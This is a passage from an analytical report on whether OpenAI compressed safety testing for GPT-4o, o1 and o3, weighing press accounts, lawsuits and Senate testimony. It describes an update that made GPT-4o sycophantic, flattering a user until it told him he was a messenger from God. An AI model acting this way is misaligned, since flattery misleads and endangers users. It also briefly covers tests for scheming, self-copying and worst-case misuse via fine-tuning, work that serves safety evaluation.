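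Their letter also wrongly attributes to the open letter the statement that employees had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". The words come from Kokotajlo's resignation email, so the mistake presents one man's judgement as the view of a group.

### The effect on the record

Before May 2024, people who left OpenAI with doubts about its safety tests had a strong financial reason to keep quiet, while nothing comparable discouraged praise. The public record from those years is therefore probably more favorable than the views of the people who left, and an absence of complaints about the testing of GPT-4 or earlier models is not good evidence that staff were satisfied with it.

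When Saunders announced his resignation on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked why he had quit, and he answered "no comment". By June he was in the New York Times criticising OpenAI's attitude to releases. He may have become more critical in between, but he had also become much freer to speak.

The same change makes it risky to infer from the testimony that OpenAI's practices had recently become worse. Accusations multiplied from May 2024 onwards, but former employees would have begun to speak at about this time even if nothing inside the company had changed, because OpenAI had just withdrawn its threat to their shares.

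It is less clear how many people the threat silenced. Beth Barnes, a former employee who went on to lead research at the outside evaluator METR, had signed the agreement but wrote under the forum post that fear of a financial penalty never affected her decisions. She thought other pressures discouraged criticism more: ordinary confidentiality agreements covered whatever people had seen inside a company, AI companies could make life harder for critics and their colleagues, and many researchers wanted to be neutral experts, not campaigners. Hilton, who disclosed that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, added that most people are not inclined to disparage a former employer anyway.

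OpenAI's release did not remove confidentiality obligations, which matter most for claims about testing. Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit papers but was still bound by what he had signed when he joined. A former employee could now say that OpenAI was careless, but a test's dates, planned length and results might remain confidential. This may be why so much of the testimony is general. Readers therefore can't easily tell whether a witness knew the details but couldn't share them, or never knew them.

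Speaking out also carried risks, though they varied a good deal. Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his family's wealth when he made his decision, which is strong evidence that he was sincere. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, says that OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024 after he sent the board a memo about poor security, and that he then turned down equity worth close to a million dollars because he would not sign the exit papers. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information, and his memo was about espionage rather than testing. The named signers of the June letter risked less money because the company had already promised not to take away vested shares, but they could still fear lawsuits or trouble finding work. The four current employees who signed evidently thought it safer to stay anonymous.

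OpenAI had tied the agreements to equity since 2019, well before any of the releases in dispute, and used them as standard paperwork for people in all sorts of jobs, so they do not show that it was hiding rushed tests. After it withdrew them, former staff became more willing to criticise the company together and by name. In 2025, Fortune reported that twelve former employees, including Hilton and Kokotajlo, had asked the judge in Musk's lawsuit to hear their views. Their brief accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots.

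## Employees' accounts of the GPT-4o launch, May 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, sound and images, on 13 May 2024. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. On 12 July the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the framework's evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees. The article is the most direct early allegation of compressed testing, because it specifies the model, the tests and the length of time.

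Three people told the Post about the pressure to hurry. The newspaper described them only as familiar with the matter, though its headline called them employees. It did not report whether they still worked at OpenAI or whether any of them had run the tests. One complained that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process." The "we" suggests that the speaker worked at OpenAI at the time and perhaps took part in the process.

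OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held responded that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said that OpenAI had run extensive internal and external tests and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. A representative of the preparedness team, who also asked for anonymity, confirmed that the evaluations took place in a single week. He thought that was enough time to complete them but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed". He said that his team was rethinking its whole approach and had said after the launch, "Let's not do it again."

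His confirmation is probably the best evidence in the article, because he was defending the company and had good reason to dispute the figure if it was wrong. After his reply, the two sides disagreed mainly about whether a week was long enough.

### The timetable

In the autumn, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) gave a fuller account in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, based on anonymous interviews with current and former employees and others who knew the company. One source told them that safety teams had only nine days for their assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to meet GPT-4o's launch date. The Wall Street Journal had covered some of the same events a week earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024), the Journal reported that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite concerns that it had not had enough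 testing and was too risky to deploy.

These reports, together with the system card that OpenAI published in August, give the following sequence:

- Early March: outside red-teamers begin work on unfinished versions of the model.
- April: the preparedness representative sees that testing time will be tight. He agrees a "fallback plan" with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.
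- A few weeks before launch: his team begins "dry runs", books human evaluators in several cities and warns the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) that it will have limited time to analyse the results.
- Before the tests begin: OpenAI invites staff to the launch party.
- Early May: the team tests the model for a week or nine days. Nine days ending on the eve of the launch would have started on Saturday 4 May.
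- Before the launch, on an unreported date: safety staff plead with Murati for more time, and she tells them that the timing cannot change.
- 13 May: Murati presents GPT-4o in a live webcast, the day before Google's developer conference.
- After the launch: two outside evaluators test the model, a safety researcher gets a worrying result on persuasion, and red-teaming continues until late June.
- 8 August: OpenAI publishes the system card.

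The difference between one week and nine days is minor, and the longer figure may include a weekend or time spent on preparation or analysis. The report of 20-hour days is harder to take literally, since nine of them would come to 180 hours, or about four and a half ordinary working weeks. If it is even roughly right, the staff did far more work than is usual in nine days. But tired people make mistakes, and long hours do not speed up tests that require waiting, such as asking people a week later whether their opinions have changed.

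Kahn and colleagues attribute the deadline largely to Google's conference on 14 May. Their sources said OpenAI knew Google planned to show new AI features there and scheduled its own event to draw attention away from Google. Murati had sometimes delayed earlier launches when safety teams needed more time, over the objections of commercial staff, but she refused to delay this one. OpenAI denied the account and said only its internal safety and readiness processes determined its release dates. The denial fits poorly with what its representative had earlier told the Post, that he was preparing for a tight schedule weeks before he had the final model.

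His fallback plan partly answers the complaint about the party. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. So the company could reasonably expect to have something to celebrate on 13 May whatever the final tests showed. GPT-4o also received more testing than the famous single week, though how thoroughly the team had tested the earlier version is unknown. However, bad results could change which version OpenAI launched, but apparently not the launch date.

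Neither the Post nor Kahn and colleagues reported how long the team had originally planned to take, so outsiders cannot say how much time it lost. GPT-4's six months are a poor comparison, partly because they came before the graded tests existed. But the representative called the timing squeezed, and Held said that OpenAI had committed to allocating more time in future. The company evidently considered the week too short, which is enough to call it testing compression.

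### Completed, checked or not done

A test done quickly may still be complete. If a test consists of 172 hacking challenges, a team with plenty of computers could run them all in two days and get the same scores as a team that took two weeks. A team that skipped the challenges would have no scores, and a team that ran them all could still launch the model before anyone had checked the scores for errors.

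The representative said his team had completed the tests and added, "I definitely don't think we skirted on [them]." The employees in the Post's account did not contradict him. They had expected GPT-4o to pass but were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new protocol as an afterthought. But one of Kahn and colleagues' sources said the testing was "not entirely concluded or verified" at launch, although the safety team's preliminary assessment was that the model was safe.

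Most plausibly, the team ran tests in every risk category and the company launched before anyone had fully checked the results. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviewed the evaluations, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), so OpenAI does not appear to have skipped the review. But the SAG had little time, and its main job is to notice problems in the testers' evidence. A hurried review makes it more likely to miss them, even if the testers ran every test properly.

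OpenAI published the card twelve weeks after the launch. It reports the following grades under the Preparedness Framework:

| Category | What testers did | Result | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Gave the model 172 tasks from hacking competitions, with ten attempts at each | It completed 19% at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level | Low |
| Biological threats | Had experts and novices answer questions with help from the internet, GPT-4o or a version trained not to refuse | Below the medium threshold | Low |
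| Persuasion | Measured how far the model's text and speech shifted political opinions | Text beat human writers in 3 of 12 comparisons; speech did not beat people | Medium for text, low for speech |
| Model autonomy | Asked the model to carry out steps towards copying itself and gathering resources | No success in 100 trials of the complete task | Low |

The highest grade in any category sets the overall grade, so GPT-4o rated medium.

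Judging by the grades, more testing time could have mattered more for persuasion than for autonomy or hacking. The model failed every complete autonomy trial, often because it got stuck fixing simple mistakes, and it could do almost none of the harder hacking tasks. A few more weeks might have let testers find better ways to draw out its abilities, but results that poor leave a wide margin for error. The persuasion grade had a smaller margin. OpenAI described the text result as only just crossing from low into medium, and the evidence came from surveys whose outcome could depend a good deal on their design.

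The card does not show how much of this work was done by 13 May. OpenAI wrote that it ran evaluations throughout development, "including a final sweep before model launch", but gave no dates for the graded tests. The final sweep probably took place in the compressed week. Some of the published results may come from later work. The speech study, for instance, surveyed more than 3,800 people and questioned participants again a week later, which would have been very hard to fit into the same week as everything else. OpenAI had reason to do it after the launch, since GPT-4o was first released with text output only.

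According to OpenAI, more than 100 outside red-teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, worked in four phases from early March to late June. The first phase involved 10 people and the last two involved 65 each. The work began about ten weeks before the launch and continued for about six weeks after it. OpenAI told the OECD that red-teamers had several months with the model before launch. That may be true of the speech features, which were released later, but it overstates the time they had with the text model released in May. All four phases used versions that produced speech, and OpenAI asked the red-teamers to concentrate on safeguards for the risks that audio introduced.

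METR and Apollo Research, the outside evaluators that the card lists, tested GPT-4o only after OpenAI had released the text version, so their findings could not have affected the decision to launch. METR gave the model 77 long tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general computer use. Apollo looked for the abilities a model would need for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, and judged that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. The findings were broadly reassuring. The Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4's autonomy before release, so GPT-4o got less outside scrutiny on this point before launch than its predecessor, though the framework did not require OpenAI to arrange any.

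### The disputed persuasion test

The most serious claim in the later reporting came from one of Kahn and colleagues' sources. The source said that, after the launch, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion and told others internally that its risk might be "high". A grade that was still high after safeguards would have barred the model from release.

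OpenAI said that the higher ratings came from a methodological flaw in tests run after the rollout and did not reflect the model's real risk. It stood by the medium grade, the only one given in the August card's section on persuasion.

OpenAI may well be right about the flaw, since persuasion is difficult to measure and a second study can easily be worse than the first. Without both sets of results, outsiders cannot tell which was better. But OpenAI's explanation still means that two tests of the same model produced different grades, and that the company had to work out why when the public was already using it. The best concrete example of how more time might have helped is that, if the second test had come before the launch, the team could have looked for the flaw before deciding whether to release the model.

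OpenAI also argued that GPT-4o's safe use by "hundreds of millions of people" since May gave it confidence in its assessment. This is weak support because the framework is about rare catastrophes, and a model could help one skilled attacker while serving everyone else without incident. A user whom the model had persuaded of something false also might not notice or complain.

In April 2025 OpenAI downgraded persuasion in its framework, and several outside experts criticised the decision in Fortune (2025). Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. The change came almost a year after the GPT-4o launch, and there is no sign that the disputed test prompted it.

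OpenAI's launch of o1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, on 12 September 2024 was an early test of Held's promise of more time. Kahn and colleagues reported that Altman pushed for a quick release to impress investors and that many of Murati's teams thought the model was not ready. A source said that staff were still refining its responses for safety and helpfulness weeks after the launch, work they would normally finish beforehand. Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, of the board's safety committee, replied that the release had "demonstrated rigorous evaluations". The sources did not say how many days the o1 tests took, so their account supports the complaint that the model was not ready more than a complaint that testing was too short.

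### Letters from Congress

On 22 July, within ten days of the Post's article, five senators sent Altman the letter that also asked about the 20% compute promise. The Washington Post's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* (2024) presented the letter as a response to the employees' warnings about GPT-4o, but the text of the letter does not mention GPT-4o. The senators cited the article in footnotes, one of them attached to a question about whether independent experts could test OpenAI's systems before release. They also asked how the company would meet its voluntary commitments to the White House, but did not ask how long any test had taken.

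OpenAI could therefore reply in general terms. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that the company was dedicated to "rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process", according to Bloomberg.

In their letter of 8 August, Warren and Trahan (2024) asked whether OpenAI had changed its review process after the India test and after an employee's warnings that it had rushed GPT-4o through "a compressed safety timeline". They also asked whether a planned agreement with the US AI Safety Institute would let the institute delay or stop a release. In the same question, they requested a detailed account of every case in which a product had bypassed safety protocols. OpenAI could have answered this request without mentioning GPT-4o, because a team can rush a test without bypassing any protocol. They did not ask for the planned and actual schedules of the GPT-4o tests, which would have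 shown how much time the team lost.

Grassley stated the allegation slightly more strongly than the Post's sources had. He wrote that OpenAI's safety team "sped through testing protocols", whereas the sources had said that some members felt pressure to do so. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, mentioned the launch to the Senate in September 2024. None of these politicians or witnesses claimed to have seen the tests.

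### The lawsuits

The compressed week of testing later featured in lawsuits over ChatGPT and suicide. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman over the death of their teenage son, Adam. They alleged that Altman had moved up the launch to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). According to PPC Land's account of the complaint, months of planned evaluation were cut to seven days. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reports that the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project made the same claim in suits they filed that November.

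Two complaints from June 2026 support the claim with quotations that were already about two years old. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which concerns the death of a 24-year-old woman, quotes Leike's sentence about shiny products and the remark about the launch party reported in the Post, which it introduces with the words "An employee later admitted". Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) uses the same remark to support the same allegation. Neither complaint presents a new witness to the tests.

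The lawyers make two allegations that are not in the press reports. The first is that Altman "personally overruled his safety team". The Post had said only that OpenAI's leaders set the date, and Kahn and colleagues had named Murati as the person who refused more time. Altman may have made the decision above her, but the quotations do not show that he did. The second is that OpenAI cut "months" of testing to a week. This would be important if the lawyers could prove it, because the press reports do not say how long the testing was meant to last. The quoted remarks do not support this allegation either, and nothing in the preparedness representative's account suggests that OpenAI had planned to test the final model for that long.

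In a complaint, plaintiffs state what they hope to prove, and an allegation is no more likely to be true because several complaints repeat it. The suits could still produce evidence, since plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. A testing calendar from April 2024 would do more to settle the matter than further complaints would.

OpenAI's representative admitted that the timing was squeezed and that there were better ways to do it, but he maintained that the tests were sufficient. IBTimes UK overstated this concession by putting its account under a heading about a launch "That OpenAI Admits It Got Wrong".

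### Harm and the sycophantic update

No public evidence links a known harm to the compressed week of testing. The tests measured whether GPT-4o could help with hacking or biological weapons, change political opinions, or copy itself, not how it would respond to a suicidal teenager over months of conversation. Even with far more time, the preparedness team could have completed all of them without learning anything about that danger.

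Outside red-teamers covered subjects including self-harm. OpenAI also reported that during early testing some people used language suggesting they were forming a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." The company thought these cases appeared benign but wanted to study emotional reliance over longer periods. A slower launch might have given it time to start that research, though it might equally have used the time to run more of its existing tests.

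The plaintiffs may not need to show that the short tests caused the deaths. In the *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, the parents claim both strict product liability and negligence. Strict liability depends on whether the product was defective or lacked a warning. Haste in testing matters more to negligence, which depends on how careful the company was, though the parents would still have to connect the carelessness to their son's death.

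A later failure involving GPT-4o is easier to trace. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. One user reported that after an hour of conversation the model was insisting he was a messenger from God, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. OpenAI withdrew the update four days after releasing it.

OpenAI later said it had reviewed such updates by running models against test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and by having experts talk to each new model in what staff called "vibe checks". The process included no test designed to measure sycophancy. Some experts had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users in trials liked the model.

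This failure differed from the one in May 2024, when the preparedness team had tests but too little time to run and check them comfortably. In April 2025, the company had no test for sycophancy and overrode the informal warning it received. The gap was foreseeable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's own specification for its models had an entire section on avoiding sycophancy.

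The update supports the wider complaint about priorities better than it supports the claim that testing was compressed. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure for the product team behind the update, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, and a flattering model can score well on that measure. Georgetown Law also points to the cuts in OpenAI's safety staff over the preceding year. More staff might have built the missing test, but it is far from clear that the Superalignment researchers who left in 2024 would have done so, because they had worked mainly on future systems.

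## William Saunders' Senate testimony, September 2024

On 17 September 2024 William Saunders, who had signed the Right to Warn letter, criticised OpenAI's testing under oath before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. He spoke under his own name, unlike the people who described the GPT-4o tests to reporters. The hearing was the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress, according to the announcement on Publicnow (2024).

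Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley was the senior Republican. The Senate Judiciary Committee's page for *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists four witnesses, none representing OpenAI. Saunders was the only former OpenAI employee among them, though Helen Toner had sat on the company's board. Margaret Mitchell had worked at Google and David Evan Harris at Meta, so they could speak about the industry but had not seen OpenAI's launches from inside the company.

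Saunders worked for three years on OpenAI's Alignment team, which became the Superalignment team, and resigned on 15 February 2024. In a forum post, *William S's Shortform*, he wrote that he first helped develop a way for language models to point out other models' mistakes. He then worked on getting one model to explain another's internal features, and later managed four people doing related research. He does not mention working on release tests.

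### The sentence on testing

In a passage on biological weapons in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), Saunders warned that without rigorous tests, developers might miss a model's ability to help make such weapons. He credited OpenAI with having "pioneered aspects of this testing", but wrote that the company had also "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor".

When he spoke, this became "speed of deployment over rigor", according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024). TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* has the same wording. "Speed" suggests that testers lost time, which brings the sentence a little closer to a claim that testing was compressed. The written version would also fit a company that gave its testers plenty of time but relied on poorly designed tests when it launched. Saunders made other small changes as he spoke, such as saying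 "employees" instead of "engineers", so the extra words may not have been deliberate.

In either version, the sentence is more relevant to release testing than Leike's remark about shiny products is. "This testing" means the search for dangerous capabilities, which is the Preparedness team's job. "Rigor" is less clear and could refer to the length of a test, the quality of its design or how carefully anyone checked the results.

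A later answer suggests that he used the word broadly. Blumenthal read out part of Leike's thread and asked the witnesses whether they agreed. Saunders, who had reported to Leike for much of his time at OpenAI, took Leike to mean several areas where the company "was not being rigorous" with its current systems. He talked about protecting models from theft, stopping jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and supervising models that might be smarter than people. He did not mention how long tests took. Mitchell also agreed with Leike, but from her experience of other companies.

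"Repeatedly" implies at least two occasions, and Saunders named none. OpenAI issued its Preparedness Framework only about eight weeks before he left and launched GPT-4o three months after. He is therefore unlikely to have seen anyone rush the framework's graded tests for a major launch. If he was speaking from experience, he probably meant the less formal tests of earlier years, which included the long evaluation of GPT-4. If he was thinking of GPT-4o, he must have relied on press reports or on what former colleagues told him.

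### Launch dates promised to customers

Blumenthal asked Saunders whether AI companies rewarded employees for better safety features or for racing to market. Saunders replied that OpenAI often set a release date and started telling customers it would ship by then. He said the amount of safety work was "determined after picking how quickly you want to ship" and was subject to office politics. He blamed companies' enormous incentive to be seen as leading the field.

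This account describes how testing could be cut short. Once a company has promised customers a date, moving it is embarrassing and perhaps expensive. If the model is finished late, or a test takes longer than expected, testers are likely to have less time. The account is easier to check than his prepared sentence, because OpenAI should have dated copies of its customer messages and test plans, and could show which came first.

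But Saunders did not name a launch or say how he knew. A research manager could easily hear about launch dates in company meetings without learning how much time the testers had asked for.

Setting a launch date first doesn't necessarily shorten testing, either. A company can choose a date six months away and leave ample time. Testing is cut short if the company keeps that date when testers need longer. OpenAI reportedly postponed some earlier launches to give testers more time, but not GPT-4o.

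The GPT-4o launch partly fits Saunders' description, since OpenAI's leaders fixed the date before the final tests began, but the reported reason was Google's conference, not a promise to customers. His answer would be useful support for the anonymous accounts if he was describing a habit he had noticed before February 2024. It would be much weaker support if that summer's coverage of GPT-4o had shaped his memory of earlier launches, and nobody asked him whether it had.

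Saunders also referred to "testing that is rushed" when Blumenthal asked whether regulation would hold back innovation. He was describing a decision that companies might face in future, with billions of dollars invested in a system and safety concerns unresolved, rather than making another allegation. He used the example to argue that governments should set the rules in advance.

### Stolen models and biological threats

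Saunders' strongest claim was about security. He testified that for long periods while he worked at OpenAI, vulnerabilities would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. His account is first-hand, and OpenAI could check it against its records of who had access and when it fixed each flaw. He gave no dates and did not claim that anyone had stolen a model.

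He also explained why the company might have tolerated such flaws. He told Blumenthal that one of its goals was "maintaining research velocity", so it was reluctant to adopt security measures that made extra work for researchers or slowed them down. As a researcher, he would have seen this trade-off directly.

Security at OpenAI had already drawn attention in July, when Fortune published *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) and five U.S. senators asked the company how it identified and dealt with cybersecurity threats. On 16 September, the day before the hearing, OpenAI announced that it was pursuing "expanded internal information segmentation", meaning tighter limits on what each employee can access, and hiring more security staff to work around the clock. These steps would help close the kind of gap Saunders described, but many growing companies take them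 anyway, and OpenAI did not admit to any particular flaw.

Saunders' security claim is not evidence about testing, because a model that is easy to steal may still have gone through every release test. The claim does help explain why he spoke so generally about testing. Confidentiality agreements could have kept him from giving test dates, but they would normally cover security weaknesses too, and he described those. He may have felt freer to discuss flaws that OpenAI had since fixed, but the simpler explanation is that he knew about the security gaps firsthand and knew much less about the tests.

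Saunders told the senators that OpenAI's o1 was the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. That finding came from OpenAI's published results. He had no inside knowledge of o1, because he had resigned almost seven months before OpenAI unveiled it. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the unveiling came in the week before the hearing.

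The o1 result slightly weakens Saunders' complaint about rigour, because OpenAI's testers had looked for this danger, found some of it and told the public. The 2023 framework did not bar the release of a model that gave experts this kind of help. Saunders worried that OpenAI would miss important capabilities in future systems, and one success does not rule that out. But he did not point to any dangerous capability that the company had already missed.

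Saunders also testified about two subjects on which he was well placed to know the facts, and other evidence supports him on both. He said that Superalignment's leaders had struggled to get resources, and Kahn's sources said the same. He also described the exit agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff, and leaked documents confirm his description. This is a reason to trust him on matters he saw for himself.

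### Why he left, and what he wanted

Saunders told the senators that he resigned because he had lost faith that OpenAI and companies like it would make responsible decisions about AGI on their own. At the end of the hearing he said there was at least a 10% chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years, and that he had not felt comfortable working for an organisation that would not take that seriously. In July he had told a podcast that he did not want to end up working for "the Titanic of AI" (Tangermann, *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*).

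Saunders' main objection was to how OpenAI was preparing for much more powerful systems. His forecast was less extreme than Kokotajlo's, but someone who sees a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe within three years will expect a lot from a safety test. He might sincerely say a programme lacked rigour even if most software companies would consider it thorough.

Saunders also asked Congress to require third-party testing before and after release, with the results shared, and praised the regulatory framework that Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed. METR's *William Saunders* page lists him as a former member of its technical staff who had come from OpenAI, so he worked for an outside evaluator at some point after he resigned. A legal requirement for outside tests would probably bring METR more work. This gives him a small interest in the policy, though he may equally have joined METR because he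 already believed in outside testing.

### Helen Toner's answers

Toner spoke as a former director, having served on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023, when the directors' attempt to remove Altman failed. By the time of the hearing, she worked at a Georgetown University research centre. A director might or might not learn about a disputed launch, but would not normally follow the progress of individual tests.

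*Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) makes a point close to Saunders' about launch dates. Toner argued that companies are under great pressure to move fast and do not know how much testing is sufficient. She wrote that "in some companies" the launch date determines how much safety work staff can fit in beforehand, when the date should depend on reaching a clear safety bar. She asked the senators to imagine planning rocket launches the same way. She did not name the companies, but in her next paragraph she wrote that her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

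Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, acknowledging that she could not discuss everything. She gave two examples that the press had already reported: the release of GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval, and the launch of GPT-4o, before which she said people inside OpenAI had raised concerns about the company's inability to fully carry out its safety commitments. She had left the board six months before the GPT-4o launch and was repeating what others had said, so her answer adds no new evidence about the week of testing. The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years* said she reported cases where companies ignored safety concerns to release products faster, which is a stronger claim than the one she made about GPT-4o.

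One of Toner's answers partly supported OpenAI. Hawley read out Altman's 2023 assurance to the Senate that before releasing any new system, the company tests it extensively, brings in external experts, improves the model's behaviour and puts safety and monitoring systems in place. He asked whether that was accurate in her experience. Toner replied that it was "possible to characterize the company's activities accurately that way", but that the question was how much is enough, who decides and what incentives drive the decision.

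She had fallen out with Altman, and Hawley had just asked her about inaccurate information that Altman gave the board, so she could easily have said if she thought his description was false. Her "yes" is therefore fairly good evidence that OpenAI did each of these things while she was a director. It cannot cover GPT-4o, and it doesn't show how well the company did them. "Extensive" could mean six months of tests or one week of intensive testing.

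Toner, who asked how much is enough, pointed out in her written testimony that there are no agreed scientific methods for assessing what risks a model poses. If so, even a witness who knew exactly how long a test had taken might be unable to show that it was too short to be safe, though they could still show that it was shorter than the testers had planned.

She then contrasted a safety team that helps shape a product from the start with one that is given the product "a couple of weeks before a launch deadline" and told to make it as good as possible. The second case resembles the reports about GPT-4o. But she immediately added, "I'm not trying to refer to any specific incidents at OpenAI", and explained that she was drawing on public reports and on what she had heard across the industry.

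Hawley then asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to vet its products and protect the public. Toner said it depended entirely on how fast OpenAI's research progressed. She had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were right, and was somewhat less concerned if they were wrong. Like Saunders, she worried mainly about systems that OpenAI had not yet built.

### An oath without cross-examination

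Blumenthal swore in all four witnesses. The oath gives some extra weight to Saunders' security claim, which is a factual statement that records could contradict. It adds much less to his claim that OpenAI put deployment before rigour, because that is largely a matter of judgement and prosecutors would struggle to prove that he did not believe it.

A witness under oath can still make an honest mistake or leave out details. If a lawyer for OpenAI had questioned Saunders, they would have asked which launches he meant, whether he had seen the test schedules, and whether anyone had finished a test late or skipped one. His answers might have weakened his claim or made it far stronger.

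The senators had little reason to press him. Blumenthal praised the witnesses' courage, and Hawley thanked them for being willing to speak up. The two senators had drafted a framework for regulating AI, which Saunders and Harris endorsed. Seven senators asked questions in five-minute rounds, but Saunders gave all five of his answers to Blumenthal. Blumenthal did not follow up on Saunders' remark about customers and release dates.

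The hearing was mostly about what Congress should do, and nobody asked how many days OpenAI had spent testing any model. In Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, a researcher who attended lists the harms that concerned the lawmakers, including election interference, deepfakes and the use of AGI in war. The recurring recommendations were whistleblower protections, research and training, and independent oversight.

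### OpenAI's response

OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly to the testimony. TechTarget published no comment from the company, and The Decoder repeated OpenAI's earlier denial that it had taken shortcuts with GPT-4o. The lack of a response is weak evidence for or against Saunders' claims. He did not tie his claim about testing to a specific launch or date that OpenAI could dispute. His security claim warranted an answer, but companies often have good reasons not to discuss their vulnerabilities.

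The closest thing to a company position is OpenAI's announcement of 16 September, published before anyone had testified. OpenAI said the board's Safety and Security Committee had reviewed o1's safety evaluation results and the criteria for judging whether the model was fit to launch. The company's leaders would brief the committee on the evaluations for future major releases. OpenAI also promised an integrated safety framework with "clearly defined success criteria for model launches".

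Such criteria would partly answer Toner's objection, provided that OpenAI could not release a model until it met them. OpenAI did not publish the criteria in the announcement or commit to a minimum testing time. Saunders told the senators that OpenAI would say it was improving, but that he and other employees who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time.

OpenAI had also recently agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test its models before and after release. Senator Alex Padilla asked Toner what she thought of the arrangement. She welcomed it in principle but had not seen the details, and said its success would depend on the timing and on how much access the testers got.

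## Steven Adler and the reports of shorter testing in 2025

Steven Adler probably knew OpenAI's release tests better than Leike or Saunders did, because he had run some of them. He led the company's testing for dangerous capabilities, according to Lawfare's *Steven Adler*, and left in November 2024. He announced his departure the following January (Fortune, 2025). That same week, Altman said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor", referring to the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that he would move up some OpenAI releases in response.

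In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing anonymous sources, that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Adler, who is named in the article, commented on a different weakness in the tests.

### Days instead of months

The reporter, Cristina Criddle, cited eight people "familiar with OpenAI's testing processes" in her article, which Goldbach (2025) reproduces in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*. The eight said that OpenAI's tests had become less thorough and that the company spent too little time and money on finding and reducing risks. Staff and outside groups recently had only days for evaluations that once took several months. Testers had six months for GPT-4, but some had less than a week for o3, a successor to o1. OpenAI launched o3 on 16 April, within a week of the article.

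Criddle described only a few sources individually. One was testing o3 at the time, and one had tested GPT-4. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff, who may or may not be among the eight, commented on which versions the company tested. Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) described all eight as company staff or outside testers. That went further than Criddle's report, since someone can be familiar with a process without taking part in it. Still, eight is more than the three people who described the GPT-4o launch to the Washington Post, and at least one of the eight described ongoing tests first-hand.

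The person testing o3 called the hurry "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster". More informatively, the person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of that model's dangerous capabilities only two months into the work, which suggests that a test lasting a few days might miss such capabilities. They also said that OpenAI was "not prioritising public safety at all", though that judgement covers much more than a tester could see.

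GPT-4's six months of testing are an imprecise baseline because OpenAI spent part of that time improving the model. The Financial Times (2023) reported that many of GPT-4's outside testers thought the safety assessment was rigorous, and that several saw the model's answers become considerably safer during their testing.

OpenAI told Criddle that automation and other efficiencies had shortened its evaluations. It maintained that it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. A spokesperson later suggested that descriptions of reduced testing were not "very fair", but the company had already conceded that the schedules were shorter than those for earlier models. The remaining dispute was whether the shorter tests found as many problems.

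### Fine-tuning for misuse

Adler talked to Criddle about fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen material. He did not tell her how many days anyone had for testing.

Testers use fine-tuning because a released model's refusals often obscure what it can do. If a tester asks how to make a virus spread more easily, the model will probably refuse, and the tester learns little about its abilities. Developers can train a "helpful-only" version to answer every request, however dangerous, but this removes the refusals without adding any new skill. To find out how far someone could push the model, the developer would have to collect specialised data, on virology for example, train the model on it and run the same tests again. This gives a better estimate of the worst case, but it is expensive because the company has to pay for outside experts, new data sets, engineers'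 time and computing power.

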